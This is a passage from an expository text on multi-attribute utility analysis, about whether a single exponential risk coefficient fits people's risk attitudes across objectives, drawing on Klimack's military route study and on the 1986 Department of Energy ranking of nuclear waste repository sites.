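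Under the exponential index form, the curve for objective i is an exponential with the coefficient cᵢ = γwᵢ, so the curves need not all bend equally. If the flood board had γ = 2 and put weights of 0.8 on homes and 0.2 on cost, its coefficients would be 1.6 and 0.4. It would accept a sure score of 0.32 on homes in place of a coin toss between 0 and 1, but would need 0.45 on cost. A researcher who compared these answers directly would wrongly conclude that the board had two attitudes to risk. The researcher should compare the ratios cᵢ/wᵢ, which both equal γ. Most of the evidence concerns two weaker requirements that are easier to check: that every curve is exponential, and that they all bend in the same direction.

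### Twenty soldiers and a route

Klimack, a US Army colonel, ran a detailed test in early 2000, interviewing 20 soldiers, 12 of them officers, about moving a unit some 600 miles to an assembly area near the front. The routes differed on four objectives: miles within range of enemy artillery, places suited to an ambush, fuel left on arrival, and travel time. He drew each soldier's value curves once and the utility curves twice, using a different method each time. In one, he asked which sure result was as good as a 50-50 gamble. In the other, he fixed the sure result and asked what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble equally good.

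The two utility curves should coincide, so the gap between them estimates the error in the answers. Its average size was 0.102 on the 0-to-1 scale, by a measure that gives more weight to the ends, where all the curves have to meet. The gap between the value curve and the average of the two utility curves was significantly larger, at 0.191. This is evidence against von Winterfeldt and Edwards's argument that errors of measurement exceed any real difference between value and utility. However, Klimack asked the value questions only once, so he could not estimate their error. If the errors were independent, the value curves would have to be about two and a half times as noisy as a single utility curve to produce the whole gap, which is possible but seems unlikely.

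Individual answers could still be very erratic. One soldier, asked about travel time by the first method, preferred the gamble to every sure result except the best possible one. When asked by the second method, he refused the gamble unless the best result was certain.

Klimack summarised each curve of utility against value by doubling the area between it and the diagonal. The measure runs from −1 for extreme risk seeking to 1 for extreme risk aversion, and he counted anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as risk neutral. The table shows how many soldiers were in each group.

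| Objective | Risk averse | Neutral | Risk seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to artillery | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Ambush sites | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Fuel left | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Travel time | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Eleven of the 20 soldiers were risk averse on one objective and risk seeking on another. No constant γ can produce both attitudes, whatever the weights. Knowing a soldier's attitudes on three objectives helped little in predicting the attitude on the fourth, and Klimack's 95% interval for that prediction covered about half of the possible range.

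Klimack fitted five kinds of curve to the 80 pairs of value and utility: a straight line, an exponential, a logarithm, a power function and a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. The sigmoid fitted best in 73 cases and the exponential in three. An S-shaped curve means the person avoids risk over part of the scale and seeks it over the rest.

The sigmoid had an advantage, though, because Klimack centred it on a midpoint taken from each soldier's own answers, which in effect gave it one more adjustable number than the exponential. Each elicited curve also had only three points between its fixed ends, which is few for telling the two shapes apart. The exponential still came within the margin of error in 44 of the 80 cases, compared with 77 for the sigmoid. These figures are poor support for constant risk aversion, but they do not show that people's curves are sigmoids.

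*An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (Klimack, Kloeber and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in a decision without money. The sigmoid again did best of five families, and constant risk aversion on value did not appear. The article is probably the published version of the dissertation experiment rather than a replication, since the designs match closely and the three co-authors had supervised or examined the dissertation.

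### Effects on the choice of route

Klimack also worked out which of six routes each soldier should take, using a plain weighted sum of values, an exponential applied to that sum, and a weighted sum of separately measured utilities. Compared with the plain sum, the exponential changed the best route for only one soldier in 20, while the sum of separate utilities changed it for six. The exponential and the sum of separate utilities gave different best routes for five soldiers. The two ways of measuring utility gave different best routes for only one. In this problem, whether the analyst allowed separate risk attitudes mattered much more than which questions the analyst used to measure them.

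The exponential had little effect partly because the soldiers were not very cautious about the overall result. To find γ, Klimack used the standard coin toss between the best level of every attribute and the worst level of every attribute. Nine soldiers could not find a combination of best and worst levels that they liked exactly as much as the toss, so he let them adjust the levels and collected four answers from each. The average index value of these combinations had a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.54, which puts the average γ between about −0.3 and 0.7.

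The same nine soldiers seemed more cautious in gambles on single objectives. Their average on Klimack's measure over the four objectives was 0.12, which would correspond to a γ of about 3 if the objectives had equal weights. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may be similarly cautious in each gamble whatever the objective's weight. If so, an analyst who measured c on one minor objective and divided it by a small weight would greatly overstate γ. The flood board could have this problem if it set γ by answering questions about cost alone and cost had a weight of 0.1.

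### Other tests

In 1985, Keller compared value and utility in 29 cases and found them the same in only three. People's attitudes to risk, after allowing for value, differed across objectives. According to Klimack, the exponential was the best acceptable curve in nine of Keller's cases, and no curve fitted acceptably in 12. In 1983, Krzysztofowicz had found more support for the exponential. It described the relation between value and utility well within a single decision, but a person's coefficient changed from one decision to another. That pattern would let a board use one γ for a flood scheme, but not carry it over to a new road.

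Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, measured both curves for 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, and again a year later. Value and utility were again distinct, and most of the farmers were risk seeking once he allowed for value. The group's attitude did not change significantly between the years, which fits Fleisher's assumption of stability, but the correlation between an individual's two measurements was low. If a person's answers about one objective agree poorly from year to year, their answers about different objectives will also disagree, even if the person has only one attitude to risk. Some of the inconsistency that Klimack and Keller found may therefore be noise, though Klimack's estimate of error within an interview suggests that not all of it is.

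A person's measured risk attitude can also vary when money is the only objective. Deck, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *A failed attempt to explain within subject variation in risk taking behavior*, gave people several paid tasks designed to measure risk taking and found that the same person behaved very differently across them. Surveys of attitudes to risk in particular areas of life did not explain the differences. Weber (1999) reviews similar findings among managers, whose attitudes to risk differed between company money and their own, and between financial and recreational risks. These comparisons did not separate the value people place on outcomes from their attitude to risk, so diminishing marginal value could account for part of the variation. Dyer and Sarin also expected a person's risk attitude to differ between roles.

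Researchers sometimes apply a risk coefficient measured on one objective to another. In *Eliciting risk preferences for intrinsic attributes*, 981 people chose among sources of town water and completed a paid risk task. The researchers used each person's coefficient from the paid task to model how they judged the risks of each source, such as its dependence on the weather.

A single risk coefficient may also miss part of what people dislike about risk. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest two reasons why measured risk aversion has only a mixed relation to what people do in daily life: measurement error, and further attitudes such as prudence, which makes people save more when the future is less certain. The usual measure of prudence, −u‴/u″, equals γ for an exponential utility function, so the formula cannot represent a board whose prudence differs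 from its risk aversion.

### Estimating γ from noisy choices

Many economists estimate risk aversion from choices instead of asking for points of indifference. People do not always make the same choice when offered the same options, so the estimate depends on a model of random error. In a common model, the probability of choosing S over R is F(U(S) − U(R)), where F is an increasing function, so people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in utility is larger.

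Under exponential utility, a person with a higher γ may choose the safer option less often when choices are noisy. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that for any two people with different coefficients, however the noise in their choices differs within the model, there is some pair of options, one safer than the other, for which the more cautious person chooses the safer one less often. The same is true if the noise varies continuously from one pair of options to another.

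To see why, compare a sure index value V with an even chance of V + h or V − h. The sure result has the higher utility, by

exp(−γV) · (½exp(γh) + ½exp(−γh) − 1) / (1 − exp(−γ)).

When γ is large, exp(−γV) shrinks quickly as V rises, so a very cautious board's utility curve is almost flat near the top of the scale. The two options there have almost the same expected utility, and the board chooses nearly at random. The table uses h = 0.2 and a logistic error model, in which the chance of choosing the sure result is 1/(1 + exp(−10 × the difference in expected utility)).

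| Sure result | Gamble, even chances | Chance of choosing the sure result, γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 or 0.4 | 65% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 59% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 or 1 | 55% | 50% |

An analyst who saw only choices like those in the last row would think the second board was less cautious. Even with the exact error model, the analyst could not recover γ from that row alone, because a board with γ of about 0.05 would choose the sure result as often as the board with γ = 10.

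Sung and Wincelberg's proof requires unbounded outcomes. They show that the model can avoid reversals if the ratio of the two utility functions' second derivatives is bounded, as it is on an index from 0 to 1, and the more cautious board chooses with sufficiently less noise. They cite an experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse people did choose with less noise. Under Sung and Wincelberg's condition, a board with γ = 4 would need about half the noise of a board with γ = 2, which is plausible. A board with γ = 10 would need about 1/138 of the noise of a board with γ = 2, which is not plausible.

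The analyst could instead apply the noise to certainty equivalents. When the choice is between a sure result and a gamble, the difference in certainty equivalents is the risk premium, which rises with γ and does not depend on V, so the reversals in the table disappear. Sung and Wincelberg prove that some reversals remain under this approach when outcomes are unlimited. They suggest replacing the exponential with a mixture of two exponentials whose coefficients the analyst fixes in advance, and estimating only their relative weight.

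The same difficulty affects comparisons between objectives. Suppose the flood board has one γ but is surer of its preferences about money than about homes. If the analyst assumes equal noise for both, the estimates will show two risk attitudes. Klimack's interviews avoid this particular problem because he asked for points of indifference rather than inferring them from how often people chose each option.

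### Description and advice

Abbas and Howard could accept all these findings and still recommend one coefficient, because they are advising people rather than describing them. The flood board's example illustrates their argument. At $0.1m per home, the board is indifferent between 700 homes for $50m and 500 homes for $30m, and between 300 homes for $50m and 500 homes for $70m. Suppose one coin toss decides between 700 and 300 homes at a cost of $50m, and another decides between costs of $30m and $70m for 500 homes. Each result of the first toss is as good as the matching result of the second, so the substitution rule of expected utility requires the board to be indifferent between the two tosses.

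Once the board has settled its sure trade-offs, a single curve from value to utility covers every objective, even if the curve is not exponential and γ is not constant. The S-shaped curves in Klimack's data are therefore evidence against a constant γ, while the disagreement between objectives is mostly evidence that people's answers are inconsistent. Some of that disagreement could still come from consistent answers, because gambles on different objectives cover different stretches of the index, and a curve whose γ is not constant may bend differently on each stretch.

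People who start from gambles can reply that the value curves are more likely to be wrong. Questions about strength of preference are unfamiliar, and a person's natural midpoint can be the wrong one for a weighted sum, as in Smith and Dyer's example about quality of life. Some evidence also supports trusting the gambles. Pennings and Smidts (2000), in *Assessing the construct validity of risk attitude*, found that measures based on lotteries predicted people's behaviour in actual markets better than a questionnaire scale did. The questionnaire was not a value curve, so this result does not show that the value curves are wrong.

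Klimack reports another explanation, from Keeney, that a gap between value and utility may indicate an objective the analyst failed to elicit. A commander might dread being blamed for an ambush but not for artillery fire, and so be more cautious about ambushes. If blame matters to the commander, it belongs in the index. But an analyst can explain away any misfit by adding an objective, so this explanation needs separate evidence that the objective exists. Other influences on choices between gambles do not belong in the index. If someone misjudges probabilities, an adviser should correct the mistake rather than build it into γ.

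An experiment could separate these readings by offering people matched gambles like the board's two coin tosses. The researcher would set the prices through trade-off questions, which avoid strength of preference, and repeat every question on another day to measure the error. They would then show people who consistently preferred one toss that their own prices made the results equally good, and let them change the prices, the choice or neither. A second group would need to hear an equally persuasive case for keeping separate attitudes, because people may agree with whoever is advising them.

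If most people in both groups changed their choices and still treated new matched gambles alike some weeks later, they would be accepting one risk attitude as a standard, and inconsistent answers would be mistakes for the analyst to correct. If they changed their prices instead, the analyst should use curved scores, as Keeney's approach allows. If they understood the conflict and kept both the prices and the preference, they would be rejecting the substitution rule, and no expected utility function, including the exponential index form, would represent what they want.

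## A test on a real decision: nuclear waste sites in 1986

The flood schemes are invented, with numbers that make the choice depend on γ. A decision the US government faced in the 1980s shows how much γ matters in a real problem. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Department of Energy to nominate at least five possible sites for burying spent reactor fuel, and then to recommend three of them for detailed study, called characterization. This meant sinking shafts to the depth of the repository, and Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put its cost at up to $1bn per site.

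Three of the five sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Hanford, in Washington State, is in basalt, and Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, is in tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. In 1984 the Department of Energy ranked the five sites by three simple methods and proposed Deaf Smith, Hanford and Yucca Mountain. The National Research Council's Board on Radioactive Waste Management, which reviewed the drafts, called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The Department then repeated the work with multi-attribute utility analysis and published its impact estimates, prices and tests (Department of Energy, 1986), so anyone can redo the calculations.

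### Who set the prices

Panels of technical specialists estimated the effects of a repository at each site, and four senior managers in the Department's waste office supplied the value judgements. Neither group saw the other's work until the analysts combined the estimates with the judgements.

When Keeney put the questions to the managers, they judged ten deaths among transport workers to be as bad as 2.5 deaths among the public in transport accidents, so a public death counted four times as much. They would pay $500m to spare the surrounding communities the worst level of social and economic disruption. They judged an even chance of 20 public deaths or none to be as bad as ten for certain, and gave the same answer whether the repository cost $6bn or $18bn. From such answers the analysts concluded that the utility function should be additive and neutral to risk, which is the exponential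 index form with γ = 0.

For the period before closure, about 80 years, the function has 14 objectives:

u = 121 − (K₁C₁ + … + K₁₄C₁₄)/200

Each C is an impact, measured in deaths, millions of dollars or, for environmental and community damage, a percentage of the worst level. Each K is the price of one unit of that impact, in millions of dollars. The constants 121 and 200 set the worst combination of levels at 0 and the best at 100, so one point is worth $200m and the whole scale covers $20bn. Each impact's weight is its price times its range, divided by $20bn.

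| Objectives | Range | Price | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository cost | $4bn to $19bn | | 0.750 |
| Transport cost | $0.2bn to $4.2bn | | 0.200 |
| Disruption of communities | none to worst | $500m for the whole range | 0.025 |
| Deaths (eight objectives) | 0 to 150 workers, 0 to 50 public | $1m per worker, $4m per member of the public | 0.0175 |
| Environment (three objectives) | none to worst | $150m for the whole range | 0.0075 |

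Cost has 54 times the weight of deaths, but only because costs could vary by $19bn and deaths by 200 at most. In its *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology*, the Department wrote that "if the ranges of such measures change, then the weights must also change". In *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), it had warned that dividing 100 points among objectives by importance was likely to be inaccurate, and preferred asking which combinations of outcomes were equally good.

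The Department's own siting rules, by contrast, ranked considerations by importance and put cost in the last group, behind radiological safety and the environment. The Department replied that ranking objectives by importance doesn't mean a tiny difference on the first outweighs a large difference on the last. That is right if a weight is the value of a swing, but someone who reads weights as importance would find it evasive.

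### The score for Richton Dome

At Richton Dome the specialists expected about 31 deaths among workers, mostly from accidents at the repository, and 8.4 among the public, mostly from traffic accidents. At $1m and $4m each, these come to $64m. The site's effect on scenery was at 33% of the worst level, which costs $33m at $1m per percentage point. Damage to historic sites adds $1m, damage to wildlife $4.5m and disruption of communities, at 20% of the worst level, $100m. The repository would cost $9,000m and transport $970m. The total is $10,173m, so

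u = 121 − 10,173/200 = 70.1.

The table gives all five sites, with impacts in millions of dollars. The last column is the expected utility for the period after closure.

| Site | Deaths | Environment and communities | Cost | Total | u before closure | Utility after closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 75.7 | 99.98 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 70.1 | 99.99 |
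| Deaf Smith | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 66.9 | 99.98 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 61.3 | 99.99 |
| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 48.5 | 99.76 |

Costs differ by up to $5.45bn between sites, while all other factors combined differ by no more than $158m. The Department explained that earlier screening had removed the sites that were poor on safety or the environment, but had not considered cost.

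### After closure

Once the repository is sealed, the concern is radioactive material that escapes. The Department measured releases as a multiple y of the limit that the Environmental Protection Agency sets for the first 10,000 years. The managers' utility curves came out so nearly straight that they adopted straight lines:

U₁ = 100·(1 − y₁) for the first 10,000 years

U₂ = 100·(1 − y₂/9) for the next 90,000 years

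A site that releases exactly the limit in every 10,000 years scores 0, and one that releases nothing scores 100.

To set the two scaling factors, the managers compared a site that releases almost nothing at first and 100 times the limit later with one that releases ten times the limit at first and almost nothing later. After considerable discussion they treated the two as equally bad, which gives factors of 0.526 and 0.474. The specialists estimated releases under normal conditions and under disruptive scenarios, such as volcanic activity, and the analysts averaged the utilities, weighting each scenario by its probability.

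Every site scored above 99.7. The agency assumed that a repository of this size would cause about 700 cancer deaths in 10,000 years if its releases were at the agency's limit. On that assumption, Hanford's result corresponds to fewer than two deaths over the same period, and each of the others to fewer than 0.2.

The analysts then combined the two periods in a weighted sum:

U = k_pre·u + k_post·E[U_post], with k_pre + k_post = 1.

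With equal factors, Yucca Mountain scores 87.8, Richton Dome 85.0 and Hanford 74.1. The Department tried every pair of factors and found that the order of the sites held until k_post reached about 0.998. Even a k_post of 0.99 implies accepting about 370 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. The sites' scores for the period after closure differ by less than a quarter of a point, so no ordinary weight on that period could change the order.

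### Tests of the attitude to risk

The Department tested risk aversion in three places. For releases after closure, it applied an exponential function that gave extra weight to the worst scenarios. Strong risk aversion made Yucca Mountain slightly less attractive, because volcanic activity there could cause relatively high releases, but the ranking did not change.

For deaths, the analysts replaced the straight line with an exponential. A person with this curve would be indifferent between 250 certain deaths and an even chance of 350 or none, while a risk-neutral person would be indifferent at 175. On a scale from 350 deaths to none, this is a γ of about 2, the same as the flood board's. Richton Dome's total rose by $13m and Hanford's by $51m, which were small next to the $640m between the closest two sites. The test involved no uncertainty, since the analysts applied the curve to their best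 estimates. The curve raised the dollar value of each further death, to nearly $2m at Hanford's level, because an exponential inside the sum changes trade-offs even between certain outcomes.

The last test put the exponential outside the sum. The Department chose two degrees of aversion by asking what sure total would be as bad as an even chance of $5bn or $20bn. A neutral person would say $12.5bn. Answers of $13.5bn and $15bn gave

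U = 195·(1 − exp(−0.00719u)) and U = 117·(1 − exp(−0.0193u)).

These are exponential index forms on a scale of 0 to 100. On the 0-to-1 scale, their coefficients are about 0.72 and 1.93, which correspond to risk tolerances of $28bn and $10bn. For each site, the analysts gave a 20% chance to the high estimates of every impact at once, 20% to the low estimates and 60% to the base case. Someone averse to correlated losses likes this arrangement least, because the high impacts all occur together. The table gives totals in millions of dollars, so lower is better.

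| Site | All low | Base case | All high | Certainty equivalent, γ = 0 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 5,312 | 9,054 | 13,376 | 9,170 | 9,488 |
| Richton Dome | 6,185 | 10,173 | 14,665 | 10,270 | 10,620 |
| Deaf Smith | 6,559 | 10,813 | 15,666 | 10,940 | 11,340 |
| Davis Canyon | 7,297 | 11,940 | 17,200 | 12,060 | 12,540 |
| Hanford | 8,832 | 14,492 | 20,693 | 14,600 | 15,280 |

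The ranking stayed the same for both degrees of risk aversion and for two degrees of risk seeking. The sites come in the same order in all three cases, and each case has the same probability at every site, so any utility function that assigns higher utility to lower totals must rank them in that order, whatever its γ or shape. The result follows from how the analysts built the uncertainty, although the Department presented it as evidence that the ranking was stable. The analysts set the range for repository cost at 35% above and below the estimate for every site, so a cheaper site had a narrower range.

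### When a weighted sum gives the same ranking

The half-variance rule shows when the exponential can overturn a weighted sum. Suppose option A has the higher average index. A risk-averse board prefers B only if, approximately,

(γ/2)·(σ_A² − σ_B²) > μ_A − μ_B,

where μ is the average and σ² the variance of each option's index. A must therefore have the wider spread, and the difference in spread must be large compared with its lead. The risky flood scheme meets the first condition, so γ matters there. Among the waste sites, Yucca Mountain had the best average and also the smallest standard deviation, about $2.6bn. With a risk tolerance of $10bn, Richton Dome would have overtaken it only if that standard deviation had been about $5.5bn.

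Such a figure is plausible for a project that nobody had built before. The Department noted that large construction projects usually exceed their cost estimates. A better test would have given each site its own range, based on what was unknown about its rock and design.

Klimack's interviews and Kirkwood's simulations, described earlier, also suggest that using an exponential utility function seldom changes a choice. An analyst can apply the inequality before asking anyone about risk. If the option with the best average also has the smallest variance, γ will rarely affect the choice.

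For the period after closure, averaging over the possible releases mattered more than the risk coefficient. The scale for releases is geometric, with two points for each factor of ten, and the base case used the specialists' best estimates of the scores. Suppose a site's release has a 13% chance of being ten times the best estimate, a 13% chance of being a tenth of it, and otherwise equals it. The average release is then about twice the best estimate, and even a risk-neutral board should use the average.

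### What changed the ranking

Reasonable changes in the managers' prices did not change the order of the sites. The order stayed the same when the Department multiplied the price of every death by 25, to $25m for a worker and $100m for a member of the public. A calculation from its estimates puts Richton Dome ahead of Yucca Mountain only when those prices reach about $62m and $246m. Doubling the price of disruption to communities did not change the order either, nor did valuing a public death at anything from one to 20 times a worker's death.

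Leaving out some objectives changed the ranking. With equal costs at every site, the top three were Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford if k_post was below about 0.57. Above that, Richton Dome replaced Hanford. When only deaths and releases were counted, the top three were the salt sites. Hanford would also move from last place to second if its repository cost came in at the low end of its range and the other sites' costs did not.

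The most serious challenge to the ranking came from pessimistic estimates of releases after closure, which combined low scores for every site with high probabilities of disruption. Under these estimates, Yucca Mountain came first only if k_post was below about 0.2, and fell out of the top three above about 0.35. By the Department's conversion, a k_post of 0.35 corresponds to accepting roughly two deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. That trade-off is hardly extreme, because the siting rules told the Department to place primary significance on the period after closure. For anyone who takes the pessimistic estimates seriously, the ranking is therefore less stable than the Department claimed when it described it as stable except under the most extreme assumptions.

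### The recommendation

In May 1986 the Secretary of Energy recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, the same three sites as in the 1984 drafts. With all the objectives included, Hanford had come last under every combination of weights and release assumptions that the Department tried. The recommended sites are the top three if costs are treated as equal and k_post is below 0.57. With costs included, they are the top three under the managers' function for the period before closure only if every other impact is valued about 72 times as highly, which means $72m for a worker's death and nearly $290m for the death of a member of the public.

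The Department did not defend the choice with such prices. It had said from the start that the analysis evaluated sites one at a time, while the decision was about a set of three. A single unexpected problem with salt could eliminate all three sites if they were all in salt, so the Department's rules called for different types of rock. Characterization provides information, and the value of information about one site depends on which others remain available, so even a correct utility function for single sites may not settle which three to study. An analysis of all ten possible sets could have measured the benefit of diversity, but it would have needed the probability that each site, and each combination of sites, would fail.

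### The board's review

The National Research Council's board reviewed the new method at the Department's request. In April 1986 it called the method a satisfactory and appropriate aid to the decision and said it had seen nothing to indicate bias. But the board did not check the site data, and at its own request it saw the scores for the period before closure for only one site.

The board was disappointed that the Department had relied on its own technical experts after being advised twice to bring in outsiders, and warned that this might hide the real uncertainty about conditions after closure. It also suggested that the managers might have drawn on value judgements from outside the Department. From the one site it saw, the board correctly expected that cost would have "a major, if not controlling, effect" on the ranking before closure. It concluded that the method was mainly useful for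 clarifying the factors in a decision and should not determine the decision itself.

### Fifteen students redo the judgements

Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, tested how much the result depended on the four managers. They asked 15 students of environmental studies at Western Washington University to draw new utility curves and set new scaling factors for the 14 objectives. At least three students drew each curve, and the researchers averaged their curves. University experts had also rewritten or extended the scales for the environment and communities. The study kept the Department's site estimates. The column headings in the published tables are ambiguous. However, one set of figures matches the Department's results, apart from a small misprint for Yucca Mountain, so the other set must be the students'.

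| Site | u before closure, managers | Rank | u before closure, students | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 75.7 | 1 | 68.0 | 3 |
| Richton Dome | 70.1 | 2 | 71.3 | 1 |
| Deaf Smith | 66.9 | 3 | 70.3 | 2 |
| Davis Canyon | 61.3 | 4 | 55.8 | 5 |
| Hanford | 48.5 | 5 | 57.7 | 4 |

In an earlier study, the same researchers had obtained utilities for the period after closure that ranged from 82.2 for Hanford to 86.2 for Davis Canyon, while the Department's utilities ranged from 99.76 to 99.99.

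Weiner and Quiggle concluded that the ranking depends strongly on who draws the curves, and that cost dominated the managers' results but not the students'. Some students could not name a maximum acceptable cost. The students' cost curves were nearly straight, and many of their other curves showed only slight risk aversion or risk seeking. Attitudes to risk therefore probably explain little of the difference between the two groups, and the scaling factors are a more likely cause.

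Giving less weight to cost cannot explain the whole change in ranking. At the managers' prices, Yucca Mountain beats Richton Dome both on cost and on the total of everything else, so lowering the weight on cost alone would not reverse their order. Either the students also put more relative weight on something that favours Richton Dome, such as deaths in transport, or the new scales changed the scores. The paper doesn't print the scaling factors, so a reader can't work out what price the students put on a death or check whether they had considered the ranges.

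The change in ranks matters less in practice than it may seem, because the task was to choose three sites and both groups put Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith in the top three. If the students' figures for the two periods are combined, these remain the top three until k_post reaches about 0.85, when Davis Canyon replaces Yucca Mountain. The study used a small group from one college, and Weiner and Quiggle thought its greatest flaw was its reliance on the Department's estimates for the sites. They recommended that representatives of the public or of the affected groups draw the curves whenever public opinion is meant to count.

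By the time they wrote, the choice was no longer the Department's. In 1987 Congress had amended the Act so that the Department would characterize only Yucca Mountain, a decision that Weiner and Quiggle attributed to political feasibility alone.
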